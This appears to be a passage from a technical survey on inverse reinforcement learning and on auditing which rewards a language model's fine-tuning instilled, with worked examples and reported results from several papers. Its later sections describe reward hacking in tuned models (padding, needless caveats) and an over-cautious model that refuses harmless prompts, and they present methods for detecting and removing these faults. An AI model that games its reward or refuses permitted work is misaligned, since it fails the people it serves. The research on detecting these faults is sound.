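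Observing the driver under a second discount factor or on different roads can remove shaping ambiguity, but it doesn't help separate the task reward from the residual. Both sides of the equation are the same function of state and action, so they predict the same behaviour everywhere. Even an observer who knew the full reward exactly would have no basis for dividing it. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in MEReQ by learning only the residual and using a fixed policy in place of the task reward.

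A neural residual $g$ that receives the same inputs as the task features can closely approximate any multiple of them. The division between the two parts then depends on the starting weights and the learning rates. For the division to be meaningful, $g$ must be restricted.

### A test for linear rewards

The simplest restriction is to make the residual a weighted sum as well. The full reward is then linear, $r_\theta=\theta^\top\phi$, with the task features and the residual features listed together in $\phi$. Suppose two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$ fit the same soft-optimal agent. Their rewards can differ only by a shaping term, so

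$$(\theta-\theta')^\top\phi(s,a)=h(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')]$$

for some $h$. Conversely, if some nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term, adding it to the reward changes the weights but not the behaviour. The weights are therefore unique if and only if no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term.

For a finite problem this is a rank condition. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row per state and action and one column per feature, and let $U$ be the matrix that turns the values of $h$ into a shaping term. With $d$ features and $|\mathcal S|$ states, the condition is

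$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}\Phi&U\end{pmatrix}=d+|\mathcal S|.$$

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a more general form of this condition is sufficient. With $k$ actions, the matrix has $k|\mathcal S|$ rows, so we can determine at most $(k-1)|\mathcal S|$ weights from one agent in one environment.

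The two-state agent has two actions, which allows at most two weights. The last of the three candidate features below uses a potential $\Phi(s)$ that is 1 in state B and 0 in state A.

| Feature | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Passes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Arriving in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Progress, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 | No |

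The feature "being in B" passes the check because it cannot be written as a shaping term. The feature is 0 for staying in A, which requires $h(A)=0$. It is also 0 for moving from A to B, which then requires $h(B)=0$. But it is 1 for staying in B, which requires $h(B)=10$. No $h$ satisfies all three conditions. A weight of $\theta$ on the feature raises the log-odds of moving from A, and of staying in B, by $0.9\theta$, so the observed log-odds of 1.39 give a weight of 1.54.

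"Progress" is a shaping term by construction, so any weight on it fits. The deposit residual is exactly −10 times this feature, but +10 times the feature would fit equally well. If a designer includes progress in this form, its weight is arbitrary and doesn't measure the agent's interest in getting to B.

If progress is defined without the discount factor, as $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the feature passes, but only barely. It equals the shaping term plus 0.1 for arriving in B, so each unit of weight changes the log-odds by only 0.1. An error of 0.05 in the estimated log-odds therefore becomes an error of 0.5 in the weight, or 5 if $\gamma=0.99$.

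Features can also pass separately and fail together. Suppose the task pays the agent for arriving in B, and the observer suspects that it also likes being there. "Being in B" minus 0.9 times "arriving in B" is a shaping term, so behaviour fixes only the sum

$$w_{\text{arrive}}+0.9\,w_{\text{be}}=1.39.$$

An agent rewarded only for arrivals, at 1.39 each, behaves exactly like an agent that ignores the task and gets a reward of 1.54 for each step in B. In this case, observing behavior under a second discount factor distinguishes them. At $\gamma=0.5$, the first agent still moves from A 80% of the time, while the second moves 68% of the time.

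If the suspected residual feature is instead pressing "move", perhaps because pressing takes effort, its weight can be identified separately from the weight on "being in B". The agent moves from A as often as it stays in B, so the weight on pressing is 0 and the weight on being in B is still 1.54.

A constant feature always fails, and so does any set of features that add up to a constant, such as one indicator for each lane of a road. The observer can compare the weights of the lanes but cannot tell whether the driver likes all the lanes or dislikes them all.

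Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for their two-environment test when the observer has to estimate the transitions. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the measure of how far the test's matrix is from losing rank must exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor, where $k$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the measure must exceed $1.8\epsilon$.

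### A firm with three features

Rolland and colleagues tried an unrestricted reward and a linear reward on a standard economic model of investment. A firm has capital $k$ and a productivity level $z$, which changes at random whatever the firm does. Each period the firm chooses an investment rate $a$, and its capital becomes $(1-\delta)k+ak$, where $\delta$ is the depreciation rate. The researchers used 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, which makes 400 states, and 20 investment rates. They then considered two firms with the same reward but different volatility in productivity.

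With an unrestricted reward, the rank was 552, but identification up to a constant requires a rank of 799. Adding firms would not have made the rank reach 799, because no firm's behaviour can show whether it gets reward from high productivity itself.

They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The corresponding two-environment test had rank 803, the rank required, and they recovered the reward exactly, including the constant. Sales depend on productivity, but the class contains no reward for productivity alone. Adding productivity as a fourth feature would make the test fail again, regardless of the number of firms.

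The grid may also partly explain the success. In the continuous model, capital follows the formula above exactly, so $k-\gamma k'$, where $k'$ is the next period's capital, is a shaping term. It is also a weighted sum of the capital and investment features. With 10% depreciation and $\gamma=0.9$, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would therefore produce the same behaviour as the true weights, whatever the volatility. On a grid with 20 levels of capital, rounding or the edges presumably break this relation. Fitting the continuous model to real firms that share a discount factor is unlikely to recover all three weights.

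The true reward was a sum of the three features by design, so the experiment confirms the theorem but can't show that real firms have rewards of this form.

### A grid with limits on the agent

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran a similar comparison with a single expert whose behaviour is limited. Limits add further ambiguity. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2 but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. It would take that action 88% of the time without the limit, so it takes it exactly 75% of the time. Under the limit, any value of at least 1.10 for the better action would produce the same behaviour. An observer who knows the task reward of 2 but not the limit would wrongly infer a residual dislike of −0.9 for that action.

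Their experiment used a 6 by 6 grid with a reward of 0.5 in two cells and limits on how much time the agent could spend in two blocks of cells. One reward class had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, and the other had a feature for each of the 36 cells in the grid. The smaller class passes the rank test, but the larger one must fail because it contains both the constant reward and a penalty on exactly the cells the limits cover.

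They inferred rewards from the expert's exact behaviour, then removed the limits and compared the agent's new behaviour with the behaviour under the true reward. With 20 features, the difference was negligible. With 36, the agent spent about 1% of its discounted time on the wrong states and actions. When the inference ignored the limits, this figure rose to 12% with 20 features and 14% with 36. In this grid, ignoring the limits caused far more error than using the larger set of features.

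### Choosing what the agent faces

An observer who can influence the agent's circumstances can look for situations that separate the features. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds soft-optimally. In their main application, a ranger has to work out what poachers want.

Suppose a poacher chooses between a northern site and a southern one. The northern site has two more units of game, and the ranger is there 75% of the time and at the southern site 25% of the time. If the poacher values game at 1 per unit and assigns a penalty of 2 to a site that is certain to be patrolled, the log-odds of going north are $2-2\times0.5=1$. A poacher who values game at 0.5 per unit and doesn't mind patrols has the same log-odds. Both go north 73% of the time, so more observations under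 the same patrols can't distinguish them. If the ranger moves all patrols north, the first poacher goes there 50% of the time and the second still goes 73% of the time.

With two sites, each patrol pattern gives only one equation and so can determine only one weight. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single patrol pattern is enough for the leader to be confident of a good strategy, however large the sample. Their algorithm chooses each pattern to learn about the weights that are still uncertain and matter to the leader. With $d$ features and $K$ observations, the leader's loss shrinks as $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can improve on the dependence on $K$ in the hardest games.

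This remedy works for features whose effects can vary separately. If the task reward and the residual reward both contain the same feature, the remedy can't determine the split between them, so the observer has to add an assumption about the rewards themselves.

### Assumptions that select one reward

The table applies six assumptions to the two-state agent, treating its whole reward as unknown. All six resulting rewards reproduce its behaviour exactly. The last column shows how often the agent would press "move" in A if the button stopped working.

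| Assumption | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Presses broken button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the state, with A worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | over 99.99% |
| Moving is worth 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |
| Actions average 0 in each state | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Average of all rewards that fit | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
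| Smallest sum of squares | −0.73 | 0.04 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 68% |

If the reward depends only on the current state, the behavior of one soft-optimal agent can identify it up to a constant, provided that the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Rolland and colleagues note that the exact condition also determines whether two discount factors are enough to identify an unrestricted reward. The two-state environment satisfies this condition.

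Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, builds this assumption into a network with two parts,

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward and $h$ is a second learned function that absorbs the shaping. Training adjusts their sum until it separates the expert's transitions from those of the current policy as well as possible, and the observer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that recovering the true reward this way requires strong conditions, such as a state-only reward and deterministic transitions. Random transitions are a problem because $h(s')$ depends on the state the agent happened to reach, while a soft-optimal agent chooses by the average over the states it might reach.

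Preferences about actions break the state-only assumption, and residual rewards often concern actions, such as effort or gentleness. Suppose an agent's only preference is to avoid pressing "move", with a penalty of 1 per press. It presses the button 27% of the time in both states. If it starts equally often in each, the best-fitting state-only reward is 0 everywhere, which predicts 50%. An observer can easily notice that misfit. But if an agent instead gets a reward of 1.39 each time it arrives in B, a state-only reward fits its behavior perfectly, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent likes being in B.

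**Normalisation.** Economists usually fix the reward of one action in advance, often the action of doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=m(s),$$

where the observer chooses the weights $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$, which add up to 1, and the average reward $m(s)$ for every state. The method, GenPQR, estimates the agent's policy $\pi$ with an ordinary classifier and then solves a linear equation by repeated regression (with $\lambda=1$):

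$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-m(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The only reward that satisfies the normalisation and fits the behaviour is $Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')+m(s)$.

If we assume that the reward for staying is 0, the equation gives $Q(A,\text{stay})=-1.61/0.1=-16.1$ and $Q(A,\text{move})=-2.2$, so the inferred reward for moving from A is 13.9. This assumption is risky because dividing by $1-\gamma$ magnifies any error in it. If the true reward for staying in B is 1.54 instead of 0, the inferred reward for moving from A is wrong by nine times that amount.

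In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a fixed reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared to 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5 while DeepPQR's rose above 4. The reference action's true reward was 0 in these simulations, so they test estimation only when that assumption holds. Rare actions also make a poor reference in theory. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on an action that the agent takes 1% of the time, the error bound grows at least tenfold.

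A better-founded normalisation uses extra data. Suppose a hospital has additional records of patients' conditions and outcomes under the same doctors, but these records omit the treatments. If the outcomes measure the reward, their average for each condition gives $m(s)$, where $\mu$ is the doctors' policy. In a simulation of this kind with 20 actions, 5,000 additional records reduced GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

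Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over all the rewards that fit instead of picking one. The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1, but they show that this favours some policies over others before any data arrive. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose value function and advantages (how far each action falls short of the state's value) stay within fixed bounds. In the family of rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent, this makes the value function as likely to be $v$ as $-v$, so it averages to zero and the average reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to scale.

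The first section described this reward, which contains no information beyond the policy. In one of their simulations, they moved the agent to a grid where every arrow key works in reverse. The averaged reward led it to press the same keys as the expert as far as possible. That is reasonable for imitating habits, but not for finding out where the expert wanted to go. Their weighting may also favour some policies over others once the environment changes.

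Averaging full rewards can create a residual where there is none. Suppose the two-state agent's true task reward is the deposit reward and the agent has no other aim. The averaged full reward is the plain reward, and subtracting the task reward from it leaves a residual of 9 for moving from A and −10 for moving from B. An observer who wants to average should average the residuals instead, which gives zero here.

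### Sparsity and rank

Another approach is to prefer simple rewards, for example those with few nonzero entries. In the two-state example, this doesn't identify a single reward. The observer can choose two values of $h$, enough to set any two of the four entries to zero, and no reward with three zeros fits, so six equally sparse rewards remain. One gives 1.54 for being in B, another gives −1.54 for being in A, and a third gives 1.39 for arriving in B.

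Penalising the sum of absolute values selects one of the six, the reward in which moving is worth 0. Whether that reward is the right one depends on the agent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two limits on the 36 weights in their grid, one on the sum of absolute values and one on the sum of squares. The absolute-value limit produced rewards much closer to the true one. They expect this is because that limit favours sparse rewards, and the true reward was nonzero in only two cells.

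Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to rewards that change over time. Their example is an agent that explores, gets thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. If the reward can change at every step, almost anything fits, so they look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recordings, each time finding the longest stretch that a single constant reward can explain. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

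If the task reward stays constant, a change of this kind could show when a residual aim appears or disappears, but detecting it takes a lot of data. In a grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps and five changes, the algorithm found all five when given the exact policy. From recorded trajectories, it needed 8 million to find all five. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. The number of changes also gives no information about a reward that drifts slowly.

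Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards made of a few unknown features whose weights vary over time. Such a reward forms a low-rank matrix when each time step is a column, so they search for a matrix that fits the behaviour and minimises a standard substitute for rank. In an experiment with two features, being at home and being at the water, they learned the reward in an open grid and tested it in two altered grids. The table gives the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour in the altered grids (higher is better).

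| Source of the predictions | Walls added | Sticky cells added |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Agent's old policy, reused | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward predicted almost as well as the true one. When walls were added, both older methods did worse than assuming the agent would keep its old policy.

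However, a low-rank reward can be divided into parts in many ways. If $F$ holds the features and $\alpha_t$ their weights at time $t$, then $F\alpha_t=(FM)(M^{-1}\alpha_t)$ for any invertible matrix $M$. For example, the features "home" and "water" could be replaced by "home plus water" and "home minus water", with the weights adjusted to keep the reward the same. Shehab and colleagues rotated the learned features into alignment with the true ones before comparing them. An observer who doesn't know the true features can't do this, so can't tell which part is the task.

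### Keeping the two parts separate

Researchers who model consumer choice face the same difficulty when they add a neural network to a linear utility, as Sifringer and colleagues did in 2020. One remedy is to give the two parts separate inputs. If the task features depend only on $x$ and the residual network takes only $z$ as input, the network can't absorb a multiple of the task features, unless $z$ predicts $x$ in the data. This assumes that the true residual doesn't depend on $x$. The assumption fails for a driver who likes the right lane only when it barely slows their progress, because that preference depends on progress, which is a task feature.

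Shaping can also make the two parts indistinguishable from behaviour, even when they have separate inputs. In the two-state example, "arriving in B" depends on where the agent ends up and "being in B" depends on where it starts, but behaviour determines only a combination of their weights.

Another remedy is to require that the residual be orthogonal to the task features, meaning that their products average to zero over the data. This makes the division unique once the full reward is known, but the task part then includes the effects of anything correlated with the task features. The agent described earlier has a reward of 2 per unit of progress and −1 per unit of harm, with harm treated as the residual. If half the offers with progress bring one unit of harm, and offers without progress bring none, then offers with progress are worth 1.5 on average. The orthogonal division therefore gives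 progress a weight of 1.5, leaving a residual of +0.5 for progress without harm and −0.5 for progress with harm. If every offer with progress brings harm, the same division for the same agent gives progress a weight of 1 and leaves no residual.

A small penalty on the squared size of the residual gives the same division, because least squares leaves a remainder orthogonal to the features. The Google Maps model that combines a network with one parameter per road link also relies on a penalty. The per-link parameters could represent nearly everything the network computes about a link, so the penalty largely determines how much of the reward each part receives.

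Penalising the absolute size of the residual works better if the agent rarely departs from its task reward. If 60% of the offers with progress are harmless, the total residual is smallest when progress has a weight of 2 and each harmful offer has a residual of −1, which is the true division. If 60% of them are harmful instead, the total residual is smallest when progress has a weight of 1 and each harmless one gets a bonus of 1.

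## Residual rewards recovered from language models

Developers of language models routinely create a base model and a tuned version of it, the same kind of pair of policies that MEReQ compares. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Someone who can sample from both the base and tuned models can try to work out what the tuning rewarded.

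### The log-ratio reward

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, and treat the whole response as a single action. For each prompt, the tuning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ under $\pi$, so the objective equals

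$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+R(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)).$$

This is the soft-optimal objective from the first section, with temperature $\beta$ and a full reward made of two parts. The term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ takes the place of the task reward, and $R$ is the residual. The solution reweights the base model's probabilities, as residual Q-learning does:

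$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one concise and one padded. The base model gives the padded answer 20% of the time and the tuned model 50%. The log-ratios are $\ln(0.5/0.2)=0.92$ for the padded answer and $\ln(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$ for the concise one, a difference of 1.39. At $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model behaves as if the padded answer received 0.139 more reward than the concise one.

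The base model's "task" here is only to continue text. The residual combines what the developers wanted from the tuning, such as helpful answers, with anything else the tuning taught, such as padding, and the formula doesn't separate them.

It also assumes that training reached the optimum. If the reward model scored the padded answer 0.3 higher, the optimal model at $\beta=0.1$ would pad 83% of the time. If the developer stopped training when the model padded 50% of the time, the log-ratio would imply a difference of only 0.139. The recovered reward describes the tuned model as it is, which may be what an auditor wants, but it isn't the reward used in training.

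### What the two models leave undetermined

**Scale.** Behaviour determines a reward only relative to the temperature $\beta$, which an outsider usually doesn't know. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) omits $\beta$ from its reward formula, so it measures reward in units of $\beta$. This doesn't affect how responses are ranked, but it makes rewards hard to compare between models tuned with different penalties.

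The residual reward can be recovered only up to a constant for each prompt, like the free number per state in the fifth section. Comparing the two models therefore shows which answers to a tax question the tuning favoured, but not whether it scored answers about tax higher than answers about cooking.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Each token's log-ratio can serve as its reward, but this is only one of many possible divisions, since potential shaping can move reward between tokens without changing the total.

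Suppose a complete refusal earns 2, everything else earns 0, and $\beta=1$. The base model opens with "Sorry" 10% of the time, always refuses when it does, and never refuses otherwise. The tuned model then opens with "Sorry" 45% of the time. The log-ratio is 1.51 for "Sorry", −0.49 for the other openings together, and 0 for every later token in a refusal. Reading these numbers as token rewards would wrongly suggest that the tuning rewarded apologies, when only the complete refusal earned a reward.

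### Guessing which model wrote a response

Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the log-ratio directly. Like the reward $\lambda\log\pi$ in the first section, it contains no information beyond the policies themselves. Researchers instead fit a separate reward to samples, which doesn't require the probabilities and yields a function they can inspect.

The fitting turns on a guessing game. Take one response from each model, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ came from the tuned model is

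$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)+\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)/\beta}}{e^{R(x,y_1)/\beta}+e^{R(x,y_2)/\beta}}.$$

The base probabilities and $Z(x)$ cancel, so there is no need to sum over all possible responses. For one padded and one concise answer, the formula gives an 80% chance that the tuned model wrote the padded one. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which Brown and colleagues used for ranked demonstrations. Here, though, the label records which model wrote each response, not which response someone prefers.

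Even with the exact reward, guesses about which answer came from the tuned model are often wrong. In the padding example, the two models give the same answer in half of the pairs, so a guess is right only half the time. In another 10% of pairs, the tuned model gives the concise answer and the base model gives the padded one, so the reward points to the wrong model. Guesses are correct in the remaining 40%, which makes the best possible accuracy 65%.

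### Linear rewards on frozen models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear reward to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had tuned to avoid toxic text. They trained only a linear layer, using the base model's frozen hidden states as features. Each training pair consisted of a non-toxic response from the tuned model and a toxic one from the base model. This choice of pairs already specifies toxicity as the difference the reward should capture.

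Let $d$ be the reward of the non-toxic response minus the reward of the toxic one. The loss is $-d$ when $d$ is positive and $-2d$ when it is negative, so wrongly ranked pairs get twice the weight. As printed, this loss has no minimum, because doubling all the weights of a reward with a negative average loss makes the loss more negative. The scale of the fitted reward therefore depends on when training stops.

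The inferred rewards correctly classified 84.2% of test comments for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also tuned new models on these rewards. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared to 6.7% with the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared to 22.2% with the original reward. The result for the larger model is weak evidence, since the original tuning had hardly changed that model.

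Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified text about equally well but differed in size, some penalising toxic text heavily and others mostly rewarding non-toxic text. Some of this variation is harmless, since rewards of 10 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −10 only by a constant. They see the variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the next application, though this is a different task from finding out what the old model was tuned to do.

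### A distribution over rewards

Some of the same researchers later replaced the single answer with a Bayesian posterior. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, again uses a linear reward on frozen features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The paper treats this likelihood as a model of noisy preferences, but the guessing game shows that it has the right form without that assumption, provided that the tuning reached its optimum, the likelihood's scale matches $1/\beta$, and the reward is linear in the features.

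The main experiments used seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward, and each model wrote continuations of about 20 tokens for prompts from a public collection. The table shows results for the two largest Llama models. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that the reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

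| Task and model | Tuned response ranked higher | AUROC on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, 1 billion parameters | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, 8 billion parameters | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The first column probably reflects more than the removal of toxic text. The smaller base models wrote toxic continuations at most 26% of the time, even on prompts chosen for their high risk. If the tuning had only replaced these with ordinary continuations, a perfect guesser would score about 63%. The inferred reward must also depend on other differences, either milder degrees of toxicity or side effects of the tuning.

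### Does a narrower posterior mean a better-identified reward?

Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which falls as the posterior narrows. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 after five, while the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed about the same. They conclude that the sequential procedure reduces non-identifiability.

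The change is smaller than it looks. With one weight for each of the model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by about 16%. The paper also doesn't specify whether the single round used all the data or a fifth of it.

A more serious problem is that the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. In a Gaussian version of the problem, enough data determine the sum of the two weights to within 0.1, but leave each weight with a standard deviation of 0.71. The best independent approximation gives 0.1 for each weight. With more data, this figure would shrink towards zero while the true uncertainty stayed near 0.71. The measure can therefore fall steadily while it remains unclear which feature the agent cares about.

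A narrow posterior can also concentrate on the wrong reward. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an automatic judge favours long responses, more judged examples make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. A linear reward that lacks a feature has the same problem, as the third section showed.

The uncertainty is still useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the model itself. For a linear reward with independent weights,

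$$\mathrm{Var}[R(y)]=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(y)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. The features are standardised, so if the $\sigma_i$ are similar, the variance is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the centre of the training data.

In another test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting texts. The variance separated these texts from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and about 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. They didn't compare the variance with the plain distance, which might have done as well.

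The most demanding test was tuning the base model on the inferred reward, since training tends to expose errors that comparing fixed texts would miss. With the reward from the first round, the new model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round onwards, it wrote coherent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model tuned on the classifier. More data had clearly improved the reward, however one interprets the posterior's width. But the test used prompts of the same kind, and the researchers knew beforehand which behaviour to check.

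### A transformer reward and its hacking features

Beigi and colleagues want to find reward hacking, where a response's reward model score rises without the response improving. Their method, IR3, replaces the linear reward with a transformer of 98 million parameters. In a harder version of the guessing game, it picks out the tuned model's response from five, the other four of which come from the base model. The probability of picking each response is a softmax over the five rewards, so the rewards for each prompt are still determined only up to an added constant.

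To test the reconstruction, they tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. They state that the correlation with the known reward was at least 0.89 in every case, but they report rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The reconstructed reward agreed with the known one on 84% to 88% of pairs. Enlarging the network from 24 million to 98 million parameters raised the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.89, but doubling it from there made no difference. They suggest that the remaining limit is how much information the responses contain.

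They also trained the base model on the reconstructed reward. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 judged a model's response better than the original tuned model's.

| Model | KL divergence from tuned model | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained on reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Original tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

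The new model recovered 94% of the true reward that the original tuning had added, but about half of the original divergence remained. The tuned model may have changed in ways that its reward barely measures. Two training runs on the same true reward would also differ somewhat, and the 0.024 is hard to judge without knowing by how much.

The next step exploits the network's linear last layer. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, takes the activations just before that layer. The reward then becomes approximately

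$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i\omega_i f_i(x,y)+c,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $\omega_i$ is its fixed weight. This turns the neural reward back into a linear reward on learned features.

To decide which features indicate hacking, Beigi and colleagues need responses already labelled as hacked, roughly 100 to 500 for each kind of fault. They flag a feature if its average contribution on these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For instance, they would flag a feature that normally contributes $0.1\pm0.2$ but contributes 0.6 on hacked responses, because the increase is 2.5 standard deviations. The flagged features form the hacking part of the reward and the others form the clean part.

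In a model that favoured long responses, 22 features were flagged, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups, namely verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. In an over-cautious model, 19 were flagged, mostly related to refusals and hedging. Using the size of the hacking part of the reward to detect hacked responses gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of fault, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward model's own score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules designed for each fault. Response length alone gave 0.79 on the length fault.

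Beigi and colleagues also claim over 90% precision, meaning more than nine in ten flagged responses were hacked. They don't give the threshold or the share of hacked responses found at that precision. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.78 to 0.84. The detection score also compares responses to different prompts, even though the reward has an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Part of that constant can end up in the flagged features.

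They then retrained the tuned models to remove the faults. The first two columns of results come from a model that had exploited an imperfect reward model, and the last column comes from the over-cautious model.

| Training | True reward | Excess of reward model's score over true reward | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuning | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM, an earlier remedy | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
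| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part minus hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part, with a limit on the hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Imitating the best of 16 responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The over-cautious model kept refusing 90% to 91% of harmful prompts, so it didn't become more compliant across the board. The method had an advantage in these comparisons because it used labelled examples of each fault, while a general remedy such as a larger KL penalty uses none. Relying on those examples also limits what the method can find, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

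### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

An auditor usually wants to know what a model will do in untested situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observed behaviour may not be enough to predict this, even if the observer knows the agent's reward exactly, because the agent's actions also depend on its beliefs about the world.

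In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and gets a reward when the patient recovers. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. Among them, treatment A cures half and treatment B cures all. The AI has learned the results of both treatments correctly. Then a separate drug puts every patient at level 1. The other 60% of patients have never been at that level, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment there. In one model that fits all the data, treatment A would now cure 20% of patients and B 80%. In another, A would cure 80% and B 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI believes, and so can't predict its choice.

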